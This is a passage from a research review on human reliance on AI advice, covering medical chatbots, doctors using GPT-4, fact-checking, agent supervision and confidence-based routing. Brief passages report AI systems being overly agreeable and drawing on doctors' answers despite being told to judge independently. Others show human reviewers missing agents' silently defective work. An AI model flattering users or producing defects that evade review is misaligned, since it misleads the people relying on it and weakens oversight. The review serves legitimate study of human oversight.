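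To see what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and in 9 of those the participant never mentioned any further symptoms. One participant with the gallstones scenario told Command R+ about severe stomach pains but not where they were or how often they came. The model suggested indigestion, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026).

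The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, they gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the person supplied more detail. In two others, they wrote at length about a side issue, such as a passing mention of Saudi Arabia. One model gave a British user part of an American phone number, followed by the Australian emergency number.

Some people asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", and got narrow answers. Two people seem to have judged the advice by how confident it sounded. One held back some symptoms and later used them to test the model's suggestions. This is a sensible way to check an answer, but it gives the model less information. Thirty conversations are too few to show how common these behaviours are.

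### A headache at the cinema

In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache while at the cinema with friends. The doctors based the scenario on a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill. They also listed meningitis and cluster headache as relevant conditions.

Two participants described this headache to GPT-4o. One said they had a terrible headache, couldn't look down because their neck was so stiff, and had eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended a dark room, water and painkillers. The other reported "the worst headache ever", which had come on suddenly, with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o replied that this could be meningitis or a brain haemorrhage and recommended going to the emergency room or calling emergency services.

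Only the second person mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a classic sign of this kind of bleed. The first had read the same scenario but may not have known that this detail mattered. Even without it, the first person's description should have caused alarm, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light is a well-known warning sign of meningitis. GPT-4o could also have asked how the headache started.

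Participants could get good advice and still choose the wrong level of care. In an example that Bean and colleagues use to illustrate their design, the model correctly suggests meningitis, but the participant chooses urgent primary care when the patient needs emergency treatment. Even the participant who got the better advice had to choose between A&E and an ambulance, because GPT-4o had recommended either and only one could match the doctors' answer.

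### When the person supplies the AI's input

Overreliance and underreliance describe what people do with an answer the AI has already given, but in these conversations the answer also depends on what the person tells the AI. A participant who followed GPT-4o's advice to rest in a dark room would count as having accepted wrong advice. Trusting the AI less, the obvious remedy, would not have given GPT-4o the missing information that the headache was sudden.

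The score of the AI alone also means something different here, because a chatbot depends on what the patient tells it, whereas an AI can judge hotel reviews for a travel site without a moderator. The models scored 95% when given a text in which doctors had written down everything that mattered. That score shows how well the models can diagnose from complete information, but patients at home have no such text to give them.

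After seeing their poor results, Bean and colleagues offered two explanations from HCI research. The first is that patients may not know which symptoms are important, which is why doctors interview them. A chatbot that waits for people to volunteer information should therefore miss more information than one that asks questions. The second is that people struggle to form a mental model of the chatbot, meaning a picture of what it can do and how it will respond, when it gives opposite advice for similar descriptions. People who notice a few mistakes may also start to ignore good advice.

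One objection to the study is that people may describe their own symptoms differently from invented ones, as Stanford researcher Ethan Goh told The New York Times. Real patients have more at stake than the participants did, but they also lack the written summary that participants could consult. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) found that users also left out context in real health conversations with chatbots.

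*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) has since tested whether it helps when the AI asks the questions. In this experiment, 13,917 people described their own symptoms to an AI in the Fitbit app. The researchers, most of them at Google, built the AI on the company's Gemini 2.0 Flash model and randomly assigned each person to one of five versions. In one, the user led the conversation. In the other four, the AI asked for more information, using either standard questions from medical training or questions it chose.

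The researchers counted the AI as accurate if its five most likely diagnoses included the one the participant said a healthcare provider had given them. The four versions that drew out more information were on average 27.6% more accurate than the one that didn't. Accuracy was 77.5% with the standard questions and 72.1% with the AI's own questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

This supports the prediction about asking questions, but only for the first of the two losses, because the experiment scored the AI's list of diagnoses, not what people concluded from it or did next. In the table above, about 26 percentage points were lost before the model mentioned a relevant condition, and at least 34 were lost afterwards. This suggests that incomplete or misleading information from users was not the main cause of the drop that Bean and colleagues found, although Breda and colleagues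 largely attribute it to that.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Developers often test medical AI with questions from licensing exams. To see whether such tests predict how well people do when they use the models, Bean and colleagues selected 236 exam questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models usually passed. In 56 of 60 comparisons, a model scored higher on the questions than people using it scored on the scenarios. But high exam scores did not correspond to high scores for people. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the questions on a condition correctly, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right.

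Another common test replaces the patient with a second language model. Bean and colleagues told GPT-4o to act as a patient without medical knowledge, describe the symptoms in everyday language, and answer the same two questions after consulting one of the three models. They ran 300 of these conversations.

The simulated patients did much better than real people, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the right level of care 57.3% of the time. They were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one.

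The simulations also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on choosing the level of care in one scenario than in another, real people scored only about 2 to 3 points higher. Simulated and real scores for naming conditions showed no relationship. With only ten scenarios per model, the study could have missed a weak relationship, but the simulations could not replace real people. Bean and colleagues tested only one way of simulating patients, and a better one might predict people's results more accurately. A model playing a patient may also be more reliable than a person at passing on the details another model needs.

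Simulations remain popular because they are cheap. *Ask or Answer* (2026), a study of chatbots that correct health misinformation, uses simulated users because real ones are expensive and hard to recruit. People checked whether the simulated users behaved according to their assigned level of health knowledge. This check is useful, but it can't show that real people with that level of knowledge would behave the same way. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) proposes comparing simulated conversations with real ones before relying on them, and warns that poor simulations can lead to invalid conclusions.

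Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Symptom checkers* that written cases aren't enough either. They want researchers to recruit people before they fall ill and have them record their symptoms and the care they receive when they do. This would be slow, but it would test whether an AI works for someone who doesn't yet know what is wrong.

### Doctors with GPT-4

Doctors should know which details matter, yet they have also had trouble benefiting from a model's knowledge. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Other doctors scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next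 steps.

The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points (confidence interval −4 to 8), so a modest benefit is possible. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but it attempted each case only three times. Part of its lead may also come from thoroughness, since answers earned points for written evidence and the doctors were short of time.

Goh and colleagues suggest that the prompts may explain the difference. When GPT-4 worked alone, a researcher gave it each case in full, with refined instructions, while the doctors wrote their own prompts, often with little experience. The doctors may also have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial did not test these explanations.

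In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) changed how doctors used the model. They showed 70 doctors how to paste the whole case into a customised version of GPT-4. One group could use the AI from the start. Doctors in the other group answered first, then pasted in their answers along with the case. The AI then gave its own assessment and summarised where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor.

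| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors' first answers, without AI | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, after seeing the AI's assessment | 82% |
| Doctors who used the AI from the start | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% in the results, 90% in the abstract |

The new procedure closed most of the gap but did not produce synergy. It changed several things at once (the pasted case, the demonstration, the AI's instructions and the summary), so the trial can't show which of them caused the improvement. Doctors who answered first may have improved partly because they looked at the case a second time.

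Doctors who used the AI from the start did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered first. This fits the prediction that people cling to a first answer, but the doctors' answers may also have influenced the AI. Although it was told to analyse each case independently, it seemed from the conversations to draw on the answers the doctors had pasted in. If so, asking doctors to answer first can make the AI's second opinion less independent.

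People sometimes benefit from a model's knowledge through a plain chat window. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients in five cases, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it. These questions had no single right answer, so a list of things to consider may have been more useful than it is for a diagnosis.

It is less clear whether training alone would help. Goh and colleagues suggest teaching doctors to write better prompts, but neither their trial nor the trials with planted errors compared doctors with and without such training.

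### Newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of Bean and colleagues' experiment that uses models released in 2026. Recent studies test newer models in other ways. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) includes GPT-5.4 but has no human users, and *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* uses simulated patients. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) examines conversations from the original experiment.

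Greater medical knowledge would not help models much with naming conditions, since the older models already did so 95% of the time when given the whole scenario. Asking users better questions might help. OpenAI told The New York Times, in the same article republished by The Star, that its current models are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question than the earlier version, but this is the company's own figure and doesn't show whether people reach better decisions.

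Chatbots have more room for improvement in recommending the right level of care, even without a user involved. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, on written cases. ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home.

A repeat would also need a new kind of control group, because people who search for their symptoms today will often see an AI-written summary. Search engines rarely showed these summaries when Bean and colleagues ran their experiment.

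## Decisions with several steps

People who asked chatbots about symptoms had to describe the problem, interpret the reply and choose where to go for help, and they could go wrong at any step. Most other experiments on AI advice are simpler. The person sees a case and the AI's answer, then accepts or rejects that answer. *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle* (Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju, 2023) proposes a way to measure how complex such tasks are, so that researchers can judge which results are likely to carry over to other tasks.

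They adapted three dimensions from Robert Wood's older theory of task complexity. Component complexity is the number of cues, or separate pieces of information, that a person has to process. Coordinative complexity concerns the number of steps and how they follow from one another. Dynamic complexity is how much the cues or steps change while the person is working. The AI's recommendation, its confidence and any highlighting each count as a cue, so under this scheme an explanation makes a task more complex even when it is meant to make the task easier.

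The table applies the three dimensions to two invented cases.

| | One-line review | Intensive-care patient |
|---|---|---|
| Cues | 3: the text, the AI's answer, its confidence | 18: age, sex, 5 vital signs, 10 laboratory results, the AI's prediction |
| Steps | 3: read, look at the AI's answer, decide | 6: assess, read the prediction, order a test, read the result, treat, check the response |
| Changes | 0 | 15: all the vital signs and laboratory results |

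Salimzadeh and colleagues then surveyed 127 papers on AI-assisted decisions published in HCI conferences and journals between January 2019 and August 2022. They cite only three that considered complexity when designing the task. Tasks had 6.9 cues on average. About 34% had fewer than five, 40% had five to nine, and 26% had more. In 95% of tasks, little or nothing changed while people were deciding.

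The survey is less informative about steps, because it counts every case a participant judges as one step. The beer-review task from Bansal and colleagues scores 50 because each person read 50 reviews, while the intensive-care patient in the table scores 6. The count therefore mostly reflects how long a session lasted, and it can't show how many experiments had steps that depended on one another. The score for change can also be high when the case itself stays the same. For example, an explanation scores 2⁷ − 1 − 7 = 120 if it lets people vary seven features of a defendant and see how the prediction changes, because the score counts every combination of two or more features.

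Salimzadeh and colleagues think findings carry over reasonably well between simple tasks, nearly all of which have low stakes and need no expertise. Complex tasks differ much more in their stakes and in the knowledge and kind of answer they require. There is little direct evidence on the effects of complexity. Of the three papers that considered them, one found that teams did worse with more features, and another found that people struggled to spot the AI's errors. The third found no effect, apparently because people learned as they went.

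A result from beer reviews may therefore not apply to intensive care, and we can't say in which direction it would mislead. Checking takes more effort when there are more cues, but the experiments mostly leave out two other difficulties: a mistake in one step can spoil the next, and advice can go out of date before anyone acts on it. Even the nurses who assessed intensive-care patients only rated how concerned they were about each one and did not have to treat anyone.

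### Fact-checks in three parts

If a decision has several steps, an AI can show its answer to each one, which might help people find the step the AI got wrong. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 233 participants. Each person checked ten claims, each combining three smaller facts, against passages from Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 split the claims into these parts, and a second language model checked each part and gave an overall verdict, which was right for seven of the ten claims. Participants answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the verdict.

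The table shows the four conditions. The last two columns average the results that the researchers report for individual claims.

| What people did | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked the whole claim, then saw the AI's verdict | 71% | 86% | 34% |
| Also saw the AI's answer on each part | 67% | 86% | 24% |
| Checked each part themselves before seeing all the AI's answers | 66% | 80% | 34% |
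| Also rated how useful each passage was | 62% | 74% | 32% |

People accepted 76% of the AI's wrong verdicts when they saw its steps, compared with 66% when they saw only the verdict, and they accepted no more of its right ones. When a person's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, people kept their answer 73% of the time if they saw only the verdict, but 47% of the time if they also saw the steps. The steps apparently made wrong verdicts look better supported.

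Having people check each part themselves undid this increase in overreliance, but they also rejected more of the AI's correct verdicts, which He and colleagues interpret as underreliance. That is plausible, since someone who gets one part wrong has a new reason to doubt the AI when it is correct. But the evidence for underreliance is weaker than for overreliance, because the groups did not differ significantly in how often people with a wrong first answer switched to the AI's correct one.

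Averaged over the three misleading verdicts, people who worked through the parts and people who used the simpler procedure were both right 34% of the time. The researchers nevertheless conclude that working through the parts can beat the simpler procedure when the AI's advice is misleading. People who worked through the parts did better than those who saw the AI's steps without first checking the parts. No procedure produced clear synergy, since the best group scored 71% and the AI 70%.

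Rating the passages, a form of cognitive forcing, made the task more mentally demanding and the results worse. People who judged the individual parts more accurately did better on the whole claims: the top half scored 70% and the bottom half 58%. He and colleagues take this as a sign that the procedure works when people give the intermediate steps enough thought. But they measured how accurately people judged the steps, not how much thought they gave them, and good fact-checkers would probably do well under any procedure. Even the top half only matched the average person in the simplest condition.

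### How an error reaches the final answer

One claim was about the company behind the Orient Express. Its parts were that the company and its holding company took the name Belmond in 2014, that the company runs luxury hotels, trains and river cruises, and that it launched a luxury train with Irish Rail in 2015. The claim was true, but the AI got two parts wrong and declared the whole claim false.

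A claim like this is true only if every part is true, so wrongly rejecting the name change would be enough to make the verdict wrong. A participant who caught only one of the AI's two errors would still have answered "false". Of the participants who saw only the AI's verdict, 33% answered correctly. Of those who also saw its steps, about 15% did, whether or not they had checked each part first, but the figure was 28% for those who also rated the passages.

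The other two misleading verdicts were on false claims. In each case the AI had made one error, and correcting it was enough to overturn the verdict. On these claims, people who checked each part did better than those who saw only the verdict, by 26% to 9% on a claim about a moth and by 63% to 59% on one about a group of emigrants. Three claims are too few to establish a rule, but checking the parts may help most when a single correction can overturn the verdict.

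Small errors add up quickly when a claim has several parts. Suppose an AI judges each part correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent. It will correctly judge a true three-part claim in 0.9³ = 73% of cases, and a true ten-part claim in only 35%. A three-part claim with one false part is easier, because the AI gets it wrong only if it accepts the false part and both true ones, which happens in 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8% of cases. Sometimes it will reach the right verdict by luck, when it misses the false part but wrongly rejects a true one.

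In this experiment, people could mostly check each part without knowing the answers to the others, which He and colleagues list as a limitation. People could do worse when the steps are linked. For example, someone who wrongly concluded that the company had kept its old name might search for the Irish train under "Orient Express", find nothing, and reject that part too.

### Agents that plan and then act

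Steps are linked in this way when a language model works as an agent, carrying out a task through a series of actions, such as searching for flights and then booking one. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people supervise an agent on six everyday tasks in a simulation. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models. It first wrote a plan and then turned each main step into one action.

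Some participants could edit the plan by rewriting, adding, deleting or splitting steps. Some could intervene while the agent carried it out, by approving each action, telling the agent what to change, or choosing the action and filling in the details themselves. One group could do both, and another could do neither and just received the agent's result. The table shows how often the final result was correct.

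| Task | Agent's plan | No involvement | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights | Correct | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
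| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Involving people made no significant difference to the scores on average. The agent scored 54% alone and 56% when people supervised both stages, and those people reported a heavier mental load. No group did the tasks without the agent, so the study can't show whether the agent helped people.

The averages hide some gains and losses. Editing slightly improved the flawed currency plan but damaged all three correct ones, and in the alarm task it also significantly lowered the share of correct results. The plan for the trip to Japan was fine, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who supervised its actions had a chance to catch this, and about a fifth of them ended up with a correct result. Involvement seems to help when it comes at the stage where the error occurs, but a supervisor can't know in advance which stage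 that will be.

The currency task shows how a plausible plan can mislead people. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars in a separate transaction. The plan put both transactions in the same main step, but the agent performs only one action per step, so it left one of them out. Splitting the step would have fixed this. The tutorial had explained the rule, and the editing screen had a button for splitting steps, but few people repaired the plan.

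He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. The published figures imply that, among people who could not edit the plans, about 87% trusted the flawed plans and about 87% trusted the correct ones, so their trust did not distinguish between the two. Being able to edit did not help, and on the alarms, the trust of people who could edit was less well placed.

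The researchers were somewhat harsh in treating trust in any imperfect plan as a mistake. The agent paid the credit card bill correctly 78% of the time despite the flaws in its plan, so trusting that plan was reasonable. Trusting the currency plan, as most people did, was unreasonable because it never worked without edits.

### People reviewing agents' work in 2026

Newer agents make fewer crude mistakes, but the remaining ones can be harder to see. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken, and sometimes silently defective, meaning that it looked fine but was wrong. The researchers also analyzed interaction logs, eye tracking, physiological signals and participants' own reports. People often missed silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, which might show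 that a program starts but not that it calculates the right thing. Others misread evidence of the defect.

People who do check can still check the wrong thing. The maze experiments made checking easy by showing people exactly where to look, but someone reviewing a program has to decide what to test, and a badly chosen test can make them more confident without revealing anything.

A better display may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer to answer questions. With the usual long record of the agent's steps, people missed small errors that had large consequences. The researchers then built an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed. Focusing on assumptions worked better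 for Ghosh and colleagues, but in their experiment people had to identify the assumptions themselves. Reading a ready-made list may not prompt the same thinking.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing an agent's output can't reliably catch its errors, and that people need to supervise it while it works. The argument is convincing when an action could do serious harm or can't be undone, because reviewing it afterwards is too late. But supervising the agent as it works doesn't guarantee a correct result either. In the planning experiment, people who could approve or change every action still got most of the Japanese trips wrong.

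These experiments may also miss much of what supervision involves. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a qualitative study of software developers, criticises earlier research for relying on artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. A developer who knows the code and will have to maintain it has more reason to look closely than a participant in a short experiment. It is still unclear whether that is enough to catch silent defects.

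### Responding to the person's own reasoning

An AI could also leave the plan to the person and comment on it. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared this with ordinary recommendations in an investment task. Participants built a portfolio for a cautious 40-year-old with a ten-year horizon, choosing from 31 exchange-traded funds, which each hold many shares. They made the first portfolio without AI, then revised it twice, at simulated two-year intervals, using a different assistant each time.

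Both assistants ran on GPT-4o. RecommendAI suggested which funds to buy or sell when people pressed a button. ExtendAI first asked people to write down what they intended to do and why. It then returned their text with comments inserted in bold, such as a note that two funds overlapped. It was instructed to avoid recommending specific funds, and people could ask for comments only once.

| | ExtendAI | RecommendAI |
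|---|---|---|
| Average time on the task | 17.5 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Average increase in countries held | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Trades that reflected the AI's influence | 23% | 45% |
| Confident before seeing the outcome | 67% | 86% |
| Satisfied after seeing the outcome | 67% | 43% |
| Found that it gave new insights | 52% | 67% |
| Preferred it overall | 10 people | 11 people |

The figures for influence are not directly comparable. Those for ExtendAI count trades that were missing from the person's written plan, while those for RecommendAI count trades that it had suggested. In both cases, people might have made some of these trades anyway.

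Reicherts and colleagues conclude that ExtendAI led to slightly better decisions, because portfolios became more diversified across countries. But the average difference is less than one country, and the changes in individual portfolios typically varied by four to six countries, so the difference could easily be due to chance. RecommendAI did slightly better at spreading investments across industries. The researchers also see a sign of overreliance in the gap between people's confidence in decisions made with RecommendAI and their later satisfaction. But satisfaction depended on prices the researchers had invented, and a sensible portfolio can still lose money.

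The interviews are more informative. Some participants found ExtendAI's comments easier to judge because the comments referred to reasons they had just written down. They could also accept one comment without accepting a whole solution, which may suit decisions with many parts. Others wanted concrete suggestions and found the comments too general. People who were still making up their minds seemed to benefit most. Those who already had a full strategy tended to keep it, and one admitted looking for sentences that confirmed it. This fits the prediction that people cling to a first answer, which is a particular risk when the method asks them to write that answer down.

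An AI that starts from the person's reasoning may also be too agreeable. Some participants found ExtendAI overly positive, and Everett and colleagues suspected that their AI's supposedly independent diagnoses drew on the answers doctors had pasted in. The investment study can't show whether ExtendAI protects people from bad advice, because the researchers planted no errors and the task had no single right answer.

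The findings are also limited by the small sample of 21 participants, 16 of them men, with an average age of 30. The researchers first recruited through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, but four of the first five people knew too little about the funds. They then used mailing lists and recruited people they knew, who may have judged the assistants more kindly than strangers would. They ran no statistical tests and describe the study as exploratory.

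## People checking the factual accuracy of AI-written sentences

Companies that build language models use people's ratings of what the models write to train the models and to measure how good they are. If raters accept a false statement, a model may learn to make more like it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested whether an AI fact-checker could improve such ratings. People and the AI together did better than either alone, but mainly because they divided the sentences between them. Researchers who developed this approach at Google DeepMind have since founded Sampura Research, a nonprofit that aims to build better judges of AI output by combining people and AI.

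### 1,918 sentences and an AI checker

The sentences came from replies that the Gemini chatbot, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical claim was that certain nutrients "act as fertilizers for algae". Three trained raters classified each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct.

The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, that the researchers trained on fact-checks written by people. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, copied relevant quotes, explained what they implied for each claim, and gave a verdict. A sentence passed only if every claim in it passed.

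To measure the AI's confidence, the researchers ran the checker 50 times on each sentence and discarded any output in the wrong format, which left an average of about 33 results per sentence. The AI's verdict was the majority result, and its confidence was the share of results that matched it. If 24 of 33 results were "accurate", the confidence was 73%. This measure was fairly well calibrated.

People recruited through Prolific rated the same sentences and could search the web themselves. Individually, they were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI. A majority vote of each sentence's raters was right 80.6% of the time, although an appendix to the paper gives 84.7%. If five people were each right 75.1% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority vote would be right about 90% of the time, so the raters must often have made the same mistakes.

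### Sending uncertain sentences to people

Jain and colleagues used confidence-based routing, which they call hybridization. Agarwal and colleagues had earlier proposed this approach for chest X-rays. The AI judged the sentences on which its confidence was above 62%, and people judged the other 280. The first row of the table follows from the other two.

| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI correct | Majority of people correct |
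|---|---|---|---|
| Above 62% | 1,638 | 92.3% | 82.2% |
| 62% or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All sentences | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

The 280 sentences are 14.6% of the total, and people did 10.8 percentage points better on them than the AI. Routing them to people therefore adds 0.146 × 10.8 = 1.6 points to the AI's score, raising it to 89.3%. That is about 30 more correct verdicts, and the improvement was statistically significant.

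This is synergy, even though the AI was much better overall. The raters never saw the AI's answer, so unlike the hotel moderator, they did not have to recognise bad advice. Routing works if the AI's confidence can be used to find a group of cases on which people do better than the AI.

### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the checker could also help people with the uncertain sentences. One group worked alone and nine others saw different parts of the checker's output, with about 72 people in each group. The "opposing cases" group saw two full outputs, one with arguments that the sentence was accurate and one with arguments that it was not. The table shows how often individual raters were right on the 280 sentences.

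| What people saw | All 280 | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Opposing cases | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row and was not published. Results were similar when the display also showed the AI's confidence. People were correct 84% of the time when the AI was right, and their accuracy fell significantly when it was wrong.

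When shown the AI's reasoning and verdicts, people gained 14.7 points when the AI was right and lost about 16.5 when it was wrong. The AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences, so the net gain was 0.605 × 14.7 − 0.395 × 16.5, or about 2.4 points, which could be due to chance. If the AI had been right 87.7% of the time and people had reacted the same way, the gain would have been about 11 points. Routing leaves people with the cases where the AI's conclusions are least reliable, so it changes which kind of help works best.

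Jain and colleagues define overreliance as doing worse than unassisted people when the AI is wrong. They found overreliance when people saw the AI's verdict together with reasoning or a confidence level, even though the researchers had warned them in both the tutorial and the display that the checker could be mistaken. A bonus for accuracy did not reduce overreliance, although higher pay had done so in the maze experiments.

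Quoted evidence helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. One likely reason is that even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from a useful quote, someone who sees only the quote can draw the right one. The quotes also make the sentence easier to verify, whereas a verdict makes it tempting to skip the check. Search results alone didn't help, perhaps because people still had to find the relevant passage. The opposing cases contained twice as much text as the next longest display, and many people may have ignored them.

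The advantage of evidence is less certain than it looks in the table. Evidence was the only one of nine displays that significantly improved overall accuracy (*p* = 0.023). If none of the displays worked and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result this strong would be about 19%. Evidence did significantly better than the opposing cases and a verdict with a confidence level, but not significantly better than the other displays. Among people who could earn a bonus, those with evidence scored 72.4% and those without help scored 68.9%, but the difference was not significant.

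People may rely on an AI's verdict even when they can read the evidence themselves. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants saw an AI's verdict on a claim and its certainty, and could click to read the evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people who said they relied more on the AI used its explanations more, while those who said they relied on it less used the evidence more. This is only a correlation, and people may have looked at the evidence because they already doubted the AI.

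### When raters gain practice

To combine evidence with routing, Jain and colleagues needed enough ratings for a majority vote, so they ran the evidence display again with 264 people. On the 280 uncertain sentences, individuals were right 75.1% of the time and the majority vote 84.5%. With the AI deciding the rest, overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people had no assistance.

But the unassisted ratings came from the first round of the study, while the new experiment was open to people who had already taken part. The researchers acknowledge that practice may have raised the new experiment's score.

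A third round suggests that practice made a large difference. Unassisted individuals judged 74.1% of the uncertain sentences correctly, up from 67.3% in the second round, which made them almost as accurate as the people who had seen evidence. On the full set, their accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the third.

Evidence no longer made a significant difference. The total score with routing was 90.3% when people worked alone and 90.5% when they saw evidence. Showing people the AI's complete output, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, now reduced their individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%, and the total score with routing to 88.9%.

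Routing therefore still produced synergy, with 90.3% against 87.7% for the AI alone and 85.8% for a majority vote of unassisted people, but assistance no longer added to that benefit. When people rated every sentence with the AI's help, without routing, they never did better than the AI alone.

Jain and colleagues conclude that the best form of assistance changes as people become more skilled. Practised raters may have learned to find good evidence themselves, so the AI's quotes added little. However, the researchers did not assign practice at random, and better raters may have been more likely to return. People could also take part in several conditions in the third round, so some unassisted raters may have learned from the AI's output elsewhere in the study.

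### Confident mistakes

Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result, which they describe as a key limitation. The threshold that works best on one set of sentences does so partly by chance, so the gain may be smaller on new ones. The third round only partly tests whether the gain holds up, because it used new human ratings but the same sentences and AI verdicts.

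Rishub Jain, who led the DeepMind study, also directed a follow-up that avoided this problem. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) set thresholds on 40% of its questions and tested them on the remaining 952. The questions came from eight datasets covering knowledge, web research, long documents and detecting deception. The study used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and measured its confidence mainly from the model's own statements rather than from agreement between answers.

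Routing raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a gain of about four questions. On factual questions that required a web search, the closest match to the DeepMind task, accuracy rose from 86.7% to 88.3%, a gain of three questions in 180. The researchers estimated that the study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect as small as the overall gain, so it neither confirms nor rules out a modest benefit.

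There was less to gain than in the DeepMind study. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect routing rule would have scored about 78%. Confidence was also a poor guide to which questions those were. On the 122 with the lowest confidence, a majority vote of people scored 35.2% and the AI 37.7%, so sending all of them to people would have lowered the score. On the deception questions, the AI's confidence did not predict whether it was right. The participants were not experts, and people who knew the subjects might have done better.

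The DeepMind checker's confidence was more informative, but it still failed to flag many errors. The AI misjudged about 236 of the 1,918 sentences, and it decided about 125 of those alone. Because those sentences weren't routed to raters, even better raters couldn't correct them. They made up roughly three-quarters of the mistakes that remained when total accuracy reached 91.3%.

A model can also repeat the same mistake across answers, and *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that such errors are at least as common in larger models as in smaller ones. An organisation that uses routing could have people check a random sample of the confident verdicts. This wouldn't catch most of the errors, but it would help the organisation estimate how many there are.

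Some of the AI's apparent errors may also be mistakes in the answer key. The researchers reviewed some of the trained raters' verdicts and found them very accurate, but routing improved the score by only about 30 sentences, so even a small share of wrong labels could matter. If the trained raters and the participants believed the same unreliable website, for instance, the participants would get credit for a wrong answer and the AI would lose a point for a right one. The labels could also favor the AI, since it learned from fact-checks by another group of trained raters and may make similar judgments. Jain and colleagues expect reliable labels to become harder to collect as AI improves, which would make it harder to tell whether people are correcting the AI or introducing errors.

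### Trivia teams that mute their AI

In confidence-based routing, a fixed rule decides who answers. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when people make that choice themselves. In two trivia tournaments, 23 experienced players formed nine teams, and each team picked two AI teammates per game from a pool of 16. The AI teammates used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now outdated.

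In one part of the game, a moderator read out a question and any player, human or AI, could interrupt with an answer. A wrong answer could cost the team points and barred it from trying again. Teams could mute an AI for the rest of the game, so they had to decide whether to trust it before they knew what it would say. One AI interrupted a question about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately muted the AI.

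The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AI teammates than they would have by leaving them on. These teams got 79% of the improvement that perfect foresight would have allowed, but 73% of their decisions came too late and 18% too early. The estimates are uncertain because nobody can know whether a person would have answered correctly if the AI had stayed silent. Muting is less selective than routing because it also silences the AI on questions it would have got right.

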